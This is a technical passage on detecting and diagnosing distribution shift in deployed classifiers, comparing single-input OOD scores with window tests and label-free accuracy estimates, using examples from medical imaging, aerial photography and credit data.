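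Some of the 50 false flags may still be useful. If the score flags low-confidence predictions, some of the familiar inputs it flags will be ones the classifier gets wrong, and a radiologist who reviews them prevents those errors. For this reason Dario and colleagues, who monitor a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, count the program's errors that the monitor stops, the errors it lets through, and the correct answers it needlessly rejects, rather than the flagged images that are truly out-of-distribution.

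A window test cannot replace a single-input score for detecting a single outlier. One outlier in 1,000 inputs raises the expected flag rate by 0.035 percentage points, a twentieth of the standard error, which is too small for the test to detect reliably.

### A small share of outliers

When outliers keep arriving, their effect on the flag rate adds up. Let s be their share of the inputs. With a score that flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of outliers,

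flag rate = 0.05 (1 − s) + 0.40 s = 0.05 + 0.35 s

In a window of 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the flag rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points. If outliers make up 10% of the inputs, the flag rate rises to 8.5%, about five standard errors above normal. If they make up 1%, it rises to 5.35%, only half a standard error above normal. A test with a cut-off of 0.05 would raise an alarm on about 9% of such windows, only slightly above its 5% false-alarm rate.

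A quiet test on a 1% share is therefore no evidence that the stream is clean. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for this: choose the smallest shift that matters in practice, compute the test's chance of detecting it (its power), and draw no conclusion from the lack of an alarm if that chance is below 80%. The paper also gives a formula for the window size m, which for the flag rate takes the form

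m ≥ c² n V₂ / (n D² − c² V₁)

Here n is the number of reference inputs, D is the change in the flag rate, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single flag before and after the change, and c is 2.8 for a two-sided cut-off of 0.05 and 80% power. For a 1% share of outliers, D is 0.0035. With 100,000 reference inputs, the window must hold about 47,000 inputs, or nearly seven weeks of data. With fewer than about 30,000 reference inputs, the denominator is negative, so no window is large enough.

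In Singh's simulation of daily monitoring, the MMD test rarely gave a false alarm, but it also almost never detected a shift of 5 to 20 years in the ages on census records. The KS test detected the larger age shifts on up to 90% of days.

Very large windows can cause false alarms on familiar data. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that these became more frequent as batches grew, because small mismatches between the data and the learned model of the data became detectable. Large windows also make small threshold errors detectable. A developer who sets a 95% threshold on 1,000 reference images, intending to flag 5% of familiar images, may easily get one that flags 5.7%. A test on a window of 47,000 images would detect that error as a clear shift, as large as the shift caused by 2% outliers.

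Rabanser and colleagues' KS tests on softmax outputs were also less sensitive when few images had changed. With 1,000 recent images, the tests detected 54% of shifts that affected 10% of the images concerned, 72% of those that affected half and 84% of those that affected all. The researchers suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. The flag-rate calculation supports this if the changed images look unusual individually, because the flag rate then rises by five standard errors, which almost always triggers an alarm. But if the noise is faint and the score flags 6% of the noisy images and 5% of the others, a 10% share of noisy images raises the flag rate only from 5% to 5.1%.

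*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (Asadi, 2026) supports the suggestion more directly. Its method fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to normal data, treats each cluster as a known mode of operation, and measures the share of a window that lies outside all of them. Asadi compared this measure with eight detectors that compare whole windows, including MMD and a domain classifier, on seven datasets with 3 to 64 features per record. When anomalies made up 2% of a window, the measure distinguished these windows from clean ones with an average AUC of 0.86, compared with at most 0.73 for the other detectors. At 10%, it was best or tied for best on five of the seven datasets. An alarm from the measure also shows which cluster the data left.

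The count is useful only if "outside" is defined sensibly. Engineers commonly use three standard deviations, but a typical point in d dimensions lies about √d standard deviations from the centre of its cluster. With 36 or 64 features, nearly every normal point counted as "outside", so the detector did no better than chance. Adjusting the radius to the number of features raised its AUC from 0.50 to 1.00 and 0.89 on the two datasets.

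CUSUM can also combine weak evidence over several days. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) used one distance score both to flag single inputs and to detect drift over time. They simulated a clinic that takes 100 CT slices a day, where the share from the wrong viewing plane rises from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. Applied to single slices, a three-sigma rule, which flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average, caught 98% of the wrong slices but also flagged 15% of the right ones. The clinic would therefore get about 15 false flags and four true ones a day.

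The three-sigma rule, applied to the daily average score, raised only one alarm, a week after the change. CUSUM detected the change within two days. If the daily average stays 2.6 standard deviations from normal, for example, the three-sigma rule never raises an alarm, but CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 adds 2.1 to its running sum each day and passes a limit of 4 on the second day.

The outliers in these results were easy to detect because the network that produced the features had trained on labelled slices from both the right and the wrong planes. When the researchers added children's chest X-rays to a stream of adult ones, CUSUM again detected the change quickly, but it had already raised several false alarms.

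### A shift with no unfamiliar inputs

When pure label shift raises the share of people with the disease from 10% to 30%, the disease detector described earlier flags 34% of people instead of 18%. If the 18% is known from a large reference set, the standard error around it in a window of 100 people is 3.8 percentage points, so the rise is about four standard errors. The chi-squared test in the previous section gave a weaker result for the same rates because its reference batch also held only 100 people.

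That window contains no unfamiliar individuals for an OOD score to detect, though the score's flag rate can still change slightly. If the score flags 8% of people with the disease and 4.7% of people without it, the overall rate rises from 5.0% to 5.7% as the disease becomes three times as common. That increase is one standard error in a window of 1,000, and every additional flag falls on an ordinary patient. Asadi's count has the same limitation by design, because no inputs fall outside the known clusters when only their proportions change. The paper recommends a test of the whole distribution for this case.

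### Turning a score into a window test

A window test can use any OOD score. Dadalto and colleagues compute the score for each of 1,000 reference inputs and for each input in the window, then run a KS test on the two sets of scores. This takes only one KS test, so it avoids the Bonferroni correction that testing each softmax output separately requires.

They tried this with 14 scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table compares single images with windows of three images, all shifted. OpenImage-O contains new classes, and ImageNet-R contains familiar classes in unfamiliar forms. MaxCos scores an image by the angle between its features and the direction that represents each class. GradNorm scores it by the size of the gradients the image produces in the network.

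| Score | AUROC, one image (OpenImage-O) | AUROC, window of 3 (OpenImage-O) | AUROC, window of 3 (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| GradNorm | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MaxCos | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| All 14 combined | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Testing three images together usually works better than scoring one, but the gain is smaller than it could be. If energies were normally distributed with equal spread, averaging three of them would raise the AUROC from 0.89 to about 0.98, whereas the KS test reaches 0.93. The KS statistic ignores the direction of the change, so it is as high for three unusually familiar images as for three unusually strange ones. GradNorm did worse on windows than on single images, which shows that a good single-image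 score does not always make a good window test.

With eight images per window, the combined score perfectly separated fully shifted windows from normal ones. Windows in which only some images had shifted were harder to detect.

The combined score in the last row converts each score into a p-value against the reference images, then combines the p-values with Fisher's formula, −2 Σ ln p. Two independent p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 give 11.0, which corresponds to a joint p-value of 0.026. Scores from the same network are not independent, so Dadalto and colleagues adjust the reference distribution for the correlation between scores. On single images, the combination had an average AUROC of 0.90 over eight datasets, compared with 0.88 for the best individual score. The greater benefit is protection against choosing a bad score, because the combination was among the top four methods on every dataset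 and no individual score was.

The researchers also slid a window of 64 images along a stream whose corruption grew step by step. The moving averages of the combined score and of plain softmax confidence each had a correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's hidden accuracy. A high correlation is expected in this design because the scores and the accuracy both follow the severity of the corruption, so the result gives little evidence about streams that mix harmless and harmful changes.

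Reducing each input to one score can also hide a shift completely. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used a t-test to compare the average softmax confidence of a window with that of the reference images. For a ResNet-50 and windows of 1,000 images, the t-test reached an AUROC of 0.88, while KS tests on all the softmax outputs reached 1.00. On the two other networks they tried, the t-test came within two points of the KS tests or beat them.

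Much of the difficulty with the ResNet-50 came from particular kinds of shift. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs of new classes chosen because networks classify them confidently, average confidence scored 0.42 even with 1,000 images. KS tests on all the outputs scored perfectly with 200 or more. A window of confident mistakes has a normal average confidence, but the proportions of predicted classes are abnormal, and only the full set of outputs shows this change.

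### A comparison on aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, ran both kinds of monitor on the same shift. They trained networks to classify aerial scenes from the RESISC45 collection and tested them on UCMerced, keeping only the classes the two share. The photographs differ in location and in how they were taken. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for a ResNet-18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for a vision transformer.

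With the ResNet-18, six single-input scores had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Their FPR95 was between 83% and 88%, so most of the shifted photographs went undetected. Each score took under 4 milliseconds per image to compute, and most took less than one.

The window tests compared the network's features in batches of 16, 32 and 64 photographs and detected the shift more reliably in larger batches. The Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 photographs. It adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions, whereas the KS test uses only the largest gap. A test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, detected the shift in few of the small windows. The ranking changed with the network and the target collection, so the researchers advise choosing a test under the conditions expected in use.

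A shift that is hard to detect in one photograph can be easy to detect in a batch of 64. A score with an FPR95 of 83% flags 17% of shifted photographs and 5% of familiar ones. It would therefore flag about 11 photographs in a shifted batch of 64 and about three in a familiar one, a difference of more than four standard errors. In a batch of 16, the difference is about two standard errors.

The window tests' advantage is still hard to measure from this study. Their detection rate is the share of shifted windows that set off an alarm, so it does not account for false alarms and is not on the same scale as AUROC. Almansour and Tonguz also exclude the time needed to fill a window from the running times because it depends on the application, though they note that it adds to the true delay. A drone that takes one photograph a second needs over a minute to collect 64, far longer than either kind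 of monitor needs to compute its result.

The paper states three further limitations. Its experiment covered only three software libraries and only some of the methods in each, and one library's KS test ran faster than another's. Comparing two collections also mixes several kinds of change, so the experiment does not show which kind the monitors detected.

The UCMerced photographs contain no new classes, and the ResNet-18 still classified 84% of them correctly. A monitor that rejected all of them would therefore discard more than five correct answers for every error it prevented. An alarm followed by retraining on new photographs would suit this shift better than rejecting images one at a time.

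### Which tool suits which shift

Nobody knows in advance which kind of shift will occur, and single-input scores and window tests can both use outputs the classifier already computes, so there is usually little reason to run only one.

| Shift | Single-input score | Window test | Suitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare outlier, such as one input in 1,000 | May catch it, among many false flags | Cannot detect it | Score, with a threshold that leaves reviewers a manageable number of flags |
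| A steady 1–5% of outliers | Catches some; most flags are false | Needs a long window | Score to reject inputs, with CUSUM or a count of flags to monitor the stream |
| Many inputs from a new class | Misses those that resemble familiar classes | Detects the change quickly if outputs or features differ | Both |
| Covariate shift across most inputs | Often weak, and may reject many correct answers | Needs from tens to thousands of inputs, depending on the size of the shift | Window test on softmax outputs or features |
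| Label shift | Flag rate barely changes | Detects the change in predicted classes | Window test on predictions, then an estimate of the new proportions |
| Concept drift with unchanged inputs | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it | New labels |

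## Why one alarm is consistent with several causes

The right monitor depends on the kind of shift, but when an alarm sounds, nobody knows yet which kind has occurred. The disease detector discussed earlier flags 90% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. Its flag rate has risen from 18% to 34%, far more than chance would explain in a large window. At least three different events would produce exactly that rate.

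### An outbreak, a new scanner or a new condition

An outbreak could have raised the share of people with the disease from 10% to 30%, the increase BBSE estimated earlier. The detector would still classify 90% of the ill and 90% of the healthy correctly, so its accuracy would stay at 90%.

Suppose instead that the hospital has bought a new scanner, and its images make healthy people look ill. The disease is no more common than before, and the new false-positive rate f must satisfy

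0.90 × 0.10 + 0.90 f = 0.34

which gives f = 27.8%. Accuracy falls to 74%.

Or patients have begun to arrive with a condition that was absent from training, and the detector flags all of them. If they make up a share s of the patients and nothing else has changed, then

0.18 (1 − s) + s = 0.34

and s is 19.5%. Neither of the detector's answers is right for these patients, so its accuracy is 90% of the remaining 80.5%, or about 72%.

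| Per 1,000 patients (rounded) | Outbreak | New scanner | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 300 | 100 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 90 | 72 |
| False alarms on healthy people | 70 | 250 | 72 |
| Flags on people with the new condition | 0 | 0 | 195 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 74% | 72% |
| Prevalence according to BBSE | 30% | 30% | 30% |

BBSE gives 30% in all three cases because it uses only the 34% and the old error rates. That is correct for the outbreak, three times too high for the new scanner and almost four times too high for the new condition. A larger window would not help, because it would only measure the 34% more precisely, and all three explanations predict exactly 34%.

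A combination of causes can also produce the same flag rate. If prevalence and the false-positive rate have both doubled to 20%, the flag rate is again 34%, with an accuracy of 82%. The flag rate alone cannot determine both prevalence and the false-positive rate.

The right response depends on the cause. An outbreak calls for more beds and confirmatory tests, and perhaps for reweighting the classifier. A faulty scanner calls for new settings or a new threshold, and patients with an unknown condition need a specialist. Applying the wrong remedy can be worse than doing nothing. If the hospital blamed the scanner during an outbreak and raised the threshold until the flag rate returned to 18%, the detector would flag 180 of every 1,000 people. If 300 of those 1,000 were ill, it would miss at least 120 of the ill patients.

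Something like the scanner case has happened in breast screening. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that a commercial program's call-back rate about tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines. They cut the rate from 47.7% to 13.0% by adjusting the threshold.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's mammography system at two London screening services. The system would have called back 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold. This turned out to be suitable because the system still ranked breasts with cancer above those without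 it as well as it had on older data, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both datasets. But the AUROC is calculated from diagnoses, and the call-back rate alone would have looked the same if more women had developed cancer.

### Concept drift without an alarm

An outbreak, a new scanner and a new condition all change the inputs. Concept drift can leave them unchanged, and then no alarm sounds, as with the overnight change in the sepsis criteria. Suppose doctors narrow the definition of the disease. Of every 1,000 people, the detector used to correctly flag 90 who were ill, and half of those 90 now count as healthy. The detector still flags 18% of people and BBSE still estimates prevalence at 10%, but the true prevalence is now 5.5% and accuracy has dropped from 90% to 85.5%.

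Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an online lender. The monitors tracked the borrowers' features and the model's scores, prediction entropy and confidence. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and outcomes, every monitor showed exactly zero change in every time window. This result was certain in advance, since none of the monitors uses the outcomes.

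In two other scenarios, Solozobov altered the features in exactly the same way but changed the outcomes in only one. No label-free monitor can tell these two scenarios apart, so even when an alarm sounds, concept drift may or may not have accompanied the change in the inputs.

Many programs for detecting "concept drift" nevertheless work without labels. According to *Time to Retrain?* (2024), they assume that the inputs and their relation to the labels often change at the same time. The literature also calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in p(y|x) "real drift". *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) acknowledges that an unlabelled stream can reveal only virtual drift or a mixture of the two. A buyer of such a program should therefore ask which kind of drift the seller means.

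### A proof that one score cannot separate all causes

The flag rate is a crude statistic, but even a better score cannot always distinguish the causes. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that for almost any score there is a distribution Q, different from P, for which the score does no better than guessing at telling Q from P. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extended this to two shifted distributions in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Let φ(x) be any single number computed from an input x. Unless φ gives practically every input a different value, there are distributions Q₁ and Q₂, different from P and from each other, such that φ(x) has the same distribution under all three.

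The proof moves probability between inputs that share a score. Suppose there are only four kinds of X-ray, and the score is the true probability of each kind under P, which is what a perfect density model would compute:

| Kind of X-ray | Score | P | Q₁ | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, old scanner | 0.4 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Standing, new scanner | 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Lying down, old scanner | 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
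| Lying down, new scanner | 0.1 | 10% | 15% | 5% |

We get Q₁ by multiplying the probability of every old-scanner X-ray by one third, then rescaling the standing and lying-down X-rays separately so that they still total 80% and 20%. We get Q₂ by doing the same to the new-scanner X-rays. The score is 0.4 for 80% of X-rays and 0.1 for the rest under all three distributions, so no threshold or window length can distinguish them using this score.

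The difference between Q₁ and Q₂ may matter a great deal to patients. If the classifier correctly classifies 95% of X-rays from the old scanner and 75% of those from the new one, its accuracy is 85% under P, 80% under Q₁ and 90% under Q₂.

The monitor raises no alarm in this example, whereas the detector did raise one. The same construction covers that case, because it can start from any distribution, including one that has already shifted. If half of all patients were X-rayed lying down, the score would be low far more often and a window test would raise an alarm, but the split between the two scanners could still be anything.

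The theorem proves only that indistinguishable shifts exist, not that the shifts a hospital is likely to meet are among them. A different score, such as one that measures image noise, might separate the scanners easily. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a detector's performance means little until someone specifies which shifts it should catch.

### Several statistics at once

Jaziri and colleagues also tested whether real shifts get similar scores. They showed a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 adversarially altered images, flipped images, images with a black patch, photographs of butterflies and handwritten digits. Nine standard scores mostly separated these from ordinary test images, but the histograms for the five types overlapped heavily. The types also fell in much the same order on every score, with the altered CIFAR-10 images closest to normal and the butterflies and digits further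 away. In this experiment, an unusual score was fair evidence that something was wrong but did little to identify the cause.

Their own method, DISC, replaces the single score with a long list of numbers. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images of the source distribution. DISC adds noise to the input x at a series of levels σ, lets the network D_σ clean up each noisy version x_σ, and measures the difference in several ways:

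φ_σ^(m)(x) = d^(m)(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ))

Each d^(m) measures discrepancy differently. Some compare pixels or local structure, one compares features from another image network, and others compare textures and frequencies. Computing them at 10 or 20 noise levels gives each image a profile of dozens of values. Flipping an image, for example, shows up in the measure of local structure, while changing its subject shows up more in the network's features.

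To test whether the profile identifies the type of shift, the researchers trained a small network on labelled examples of each type. They also trained networks on the existing scores, separately and combined. The ImageNet test used three sets of difficult, new-class or corrupted photographs, plus CIFAR-10 images and handwritten digits.

| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | Type correct, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet | Type correct, ImageNet |
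|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.83 | 38% | 0.50 | 20% |
| Energy | 0.82 | 43% | 0.51 | 23% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 50% | 0.64 | 19% |
| All existing scores combined | – | 71% | – | 34% |
| DISC | 0.83 | 71% | 0.74 | 62% |

With five types, a random guess is right about 20% of the time, so the single scores contained almost no information about the type on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, feeding all the existing scores to the small network worked as well as DISC, which supports using several statistics rather than diffusion models in particular. DISC has a clear lead on ImageNet, but part of it may come from easy cues, since CIFAR-10 images are tiny and probably look smooth once enlarged.

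DISC is slower than ordinary scores because it runs the denoising network many times per image. It also needs examples of each type of shift in advance. When the researchers sorted the profiles into five groups automatically, without such examples, the groups matched the true types for 51% of images on CIFAR-10 and 48% on ImageNet. An unanticipated cause would be mislabeled as one of the anticipated ones. Jaziri and colleagues leave out label shift, which is reasonable because it cannot be seen in a single image.

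The theorem also applies to DISC. The proof requires only that different inputs share the same value of φ, which can be a list of numbers. A longer list leaves fewer inputs with identical values, so it shrinks the blind spots but doesn't eliminate them.

A window test can also combine statistics. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compares reference and new images, using a KS test on the classifier's outputs and an MMD test on features from a separate network trained on unlabeled images. If either test detects a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence and resamples the reference images to match it. If the features then match those of the new images, the method attributes the shift to prevalence. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed, and the method checks the outputs again.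 If the outputs differed before resampling but now agree, this counts as evidence that prevalence changed as well.

The method was tested on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, with shifts created by resampling real images. With 1,000 new images, it correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 images (250 exams for mammograms), it identified 89% of the shifts caused by a different mix of scanners or sites.

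The method would probably recognize the outbreak if applied to the detector, but the new scanner is harder to identify. Resampling the reference data to a prevalence of 30% makes the flag rates agree, so if the scanner's false alarms also have about the same predicted probabilities as real cases, the method will report a mixture of scanner and prevalence shift even though prevalence has not changed. The experiments provide little evidence about this situation, because the output test detected only 25% of the scanner shifts on mammograms, so most of them must have barely affected the classifier's answers. The method also has no category for a new condition, and Roschewitz and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish a change of scanner from a change in the patient population.

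### Assumptions and outside knowledge

The easiest way to choose between causes is to rule some out by assumption, as BBSE does when it assumes label shift. Checking the reweighted features, as Lipton and colleagues do, can reveal some violations of that assumption but cannot prove it true.

Background knowledge sometimes shows that an assumption is implausible. In Kelly and colleagues' retrospective study of 115,973 women, the system detected 54.1% of cancers and wrongly called back 5.7% of the other women. It called back 6.3% of women on one older type of machine and 10.9% on a newer model from the same manufacturer. Assuming the machine made no difference to the images, BBSE would estimate that about 11% of the women on the newer model had cancer, compared with 1.7% of all women in the study. A sixfold difference is implausible, so a change in the images is the more likely explanation.

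Records of where and when each input originated can also help distinguish the causes. Suppose half the hospital's X-rays now come from the new scanner. If the scanner is the cause, the classifier should flag 50% of the new scanner's patients and still flag 18% of the old one's, which averages to 34%. In an outbreak that affects everyone alike, it should flag 34% of patients on both scanners. This comparison misleads if the new scanner is in the emergency department, where patients are sicker anyway.

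The records must also contain the relevant attribute. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* collected the settings stored with images from 498 machines, most of those in the UK screening programme, and found a range of software versions, processing settings and dose levels. A hospital could use such data to check whether an alarm coincided with an upgrade. But the audit did not measure how much the settings affect any AI system, so matching dates would show only that the upgrade is a possible cause.

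### A few labels

Labels help identify the cause more than any of this, and a few can be enough. In the outbreak, 79% of flagged patients have the disease, compared with 26% if the scanner is at fault and 21% if a new condition has arrived. If a doctor examined 20 flagged patients chosen at random, about 16 would be expected to have the disease in the outbreak and four or five otherwise. A count above ten would point to the outbreak, and a count of ten or fewer would rule it out, with less than a 1% chance of error either way.

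Telling the scanner from the new condition by counting cases of the disease would take about 400 labels, because the two rates, 26% and 21%, are so close. The doctor's notes would work better, since about 11 of the 20 patients would have the new condition if it were the cause. But someone would have to recognize the condition, and if it were recorded under an old name, as early COVID-19 cases were, it would look like an outbreak.

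Labels can also reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but labeling only flagged patients is not enough, because the definition of illness may have changed for people the detector passes as healthy. If new criteria classed 5% of them as ill, a random sample of 20 unflagged patients would include none of these cases about a third of the time.

Prinster and colleagues use a main betting test that relies on labels and a second test that monitors only how far new inputs lie from earlier ones. When the second test detects a change, the method reweights the reference data to allow for covariate shift. If the main test still raises an alarm, the remaining explanations are concept drift and a covariate shift too extreme for the reweighting to handle.

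Labelled data do not always identify a single cause either. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes tests that search labelled data for the variables behind a drop in performance, but a human expert has to verify which of them are root causes. The tests keep any variable that the data do not rule out, so a small sample can leave many candidates.

Labels also arrive late, after 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit, according to Solozobov. By the time a lender has the labels to identify the cause of a shift, a different shift may have replaced it.

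## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

After an alarm, the people running the classifier need to know whether it still works, and often it does. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear example in COIL-100, a collection of photographs showing 100 objects from all sides. They used the views from 0° to 175° as reference data and those from 180° to 355° as new data. Their tests detected this shift, but the classifier did no worse on the new views. When the researchers mixed the angles at random, the tests correctly detected no shift. The tests also detected a harmless shift in the official MNIST split, with its slanted sixes.

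Harmless alarms still have a cost. Singh warns that engineers who receive too many begin to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

### Labelling only the strangest inputs

Rabanser and colleagues propose a test of harm that needs a few labels. It uses the domain classifier, the network that learns to tell reference images from recent ones. An expert labels the recent images that this network most confidently classifies as recent, and the researchers compare those labels with the deployed classifier's predictions. If accuracy on these images is lower than on the reference data by more than a margin the user chooses, they call the shift harmful.

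Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of reference images and an expert labels the 20 strangest recent ones. If accuracy had not dropped, we would expect one error, and four or more would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that this test needs labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the window, or 10 to 100 in a window of 10,000. They acknowledge that having an expert available at all is a strong assumption.

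The strangest images are not a random sample, so the classifier's accuracy on them can differ greatly from its accuracy on the whole window. If noise affects 10% of the images and halves accuracy on them, from 95% to 47.5%, accuracy over the window is still about 90%. The test would report about 47.5%, correctly identifying the noise as harmful but overstating the overall loss of accuracy. A random sample would give an unbiased estimate, but detecting a drop from 95% to 90% four times out of five would take roughly 170 labels.

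The test can also wrongly indicate that a shift is harmless. If the images that look new are easy to classify and the errors occur on images that look familiar, the expert never sees the errors.

### Alarms and accuracy in hospitals

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied how the arrival of COVID-19 affected a chest X-ray classifier. They used 239,235 X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system near Toronto, and a network that predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia. At each step, an MMD test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later one, using both the network's outputs and features from an autoencoder. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay. AUROC here is the probability that the network ranks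 a patient with a finding above one without it. The network's average AUROC over the 14 findings barely changed.

That stable average is weaker evidence of a harmless shift than it seems. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, but the measures for individual findings moved more. AUROC depends only on how the network ranks patients, so it can stay the same while every score rises and many more healthy patients cross the threshold. A program extracted the "true" findings from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that such a program can also become less accurate when the patients change.

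In the Toronto study of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, Subasri and colleagues found that the shifts they detected came with a lower AUROC, a lower AUPRC, or both. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes the share of the model's flags that are correct at each level of recall. After one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which is used to diagnose heart attacks, the monitor detected no shift. However, the researchers chose the comparisons because they expected harmful shifts, so the study provides little evidence about how often an alarm in ordinary use is harmless.

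Whether a shift counts as harmful can depend on the measure, so a hospital has to choose its measure before it can say whether an alarm was harmless. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while its AUPRC fell by 0.26. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* cites the opposite case, in which the AUROC of a model predicting emergency department admissions fell and its AUPRC rose at the start of the pandemic. It attributes both changes to a shift in the outcome the model was predicting. AUPRC tends to rise when positive cases become more common, because a larger share of flags is then correct even if the model is no better at ranking patients.

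*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why a shift can raise an alarm without doing harm. A chest X-ray network computes 1,024 features h for each image, and its last layer turns them into logits z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. If a change δ in the features satisfies Wδ = 0, the logits, and therefore the predictions, do not change. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm for all six, while the same test on the logits raised none.

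They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness, blurring or rotating them, and ran two public classifiers on them. The feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit test in 52%. In a typical case, about 87% of the squared change in the features lay in directions that the last layer ignores.

The size of the shift in the average predicted probabilities was the best predictor of harm to the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. It predicted the increase in the score to within 0.007 on average, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average increase seen under other kinds of alteration. The feature signals did no better than that guess. For loss of AUROC, however, an MMD measure on the features did best, and the probability signal did worse than guessing. The alterations were artificial, and both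 classifiers were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. But the tests on features and on logits disagreed in the same way on two somewhat stronger networks.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs

A monitor can try to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new data directly instead of interpreting an alarm. Every such method must assume that something measured on labelled reference data still holds.

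Average thresholded confidence assumes that the number of low-confidence answers keeps matching the number of errors. Let c(x) be the classifier's confidence in its answer for input x. The method chooses a threshold t so that

share of reference inputs with c(x) < t = error rate on reference inputs

and then estimates the accuracy on m new inputs x′_j as

(1/m) Σ_j 1[c(x′_j) ≥ t]

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a classifier with 90% accuracy on 1,000 reference images, t lies just above the 100th lowest confidence, which might be 0.70. If 25% of the new images have a confidence below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The low-confidence images need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong, as long as the two numbers stay equal. Mistakes made with high confidence break the assumption. If the new scanner described earlier makes healthy people look ill and the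 classifier is as sure as ever, the estimate stays at 90% when the true accuracy is 74%.

Agreement between models relies on a different assumption. Suppose two separately trained classifiers each have an error rate e on a two-class problem, and both are wrong on a share s of the inputs. They then disagree on a share

2(e − s)

of the inputs, and we can measure that share without labels. It equals the error rate only if s = e/2, meaning that the classifiers have half their errors in common. If a shift raises both error rates to 30% and 28% of inputs now fool both classifiers, they disagree on only 4%. Reading that as the error rate would suggest an accuracy of 96% when it is really 70%.

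A version called agreement-on-the-line uses a whole group of models to correct for shared errors. It plots each pair's agreement on the new data against the same pair's agreement on the reference data, fits a line with slope a and intercept b, and applies that line to accuracy:

accuracy of f on new data ≈ a × (accuracy of f on reference data) + b

If the line fitted to the classifiers' agreement rates has slope a = 1.2 and intercept b = −0.3, for example, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the reference data would have an estimated accuracy of 84% on the new data. (In practice, researchers usually first apply a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 1.) The method assumes that accuracy and agreement follow the same line. A hospital with one classifier would have to train or obtain several more to use it.

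Density-ratio reweighting starts from labelled reference data and gives more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common:

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ_i w(x_i) 1[f(x_i) = y_i], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

In the earlier example, a classifier is right for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older ones, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. Each older patient in the reference data gets a weight of 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The estimated accuracy after the shift is 0.2 × 3 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 86%, which is correct. For images, nobody knows the densities, but a domain classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new images can estimate the ratio of new to old density. If it gives x a probability d(x) of being new, the weight is w(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

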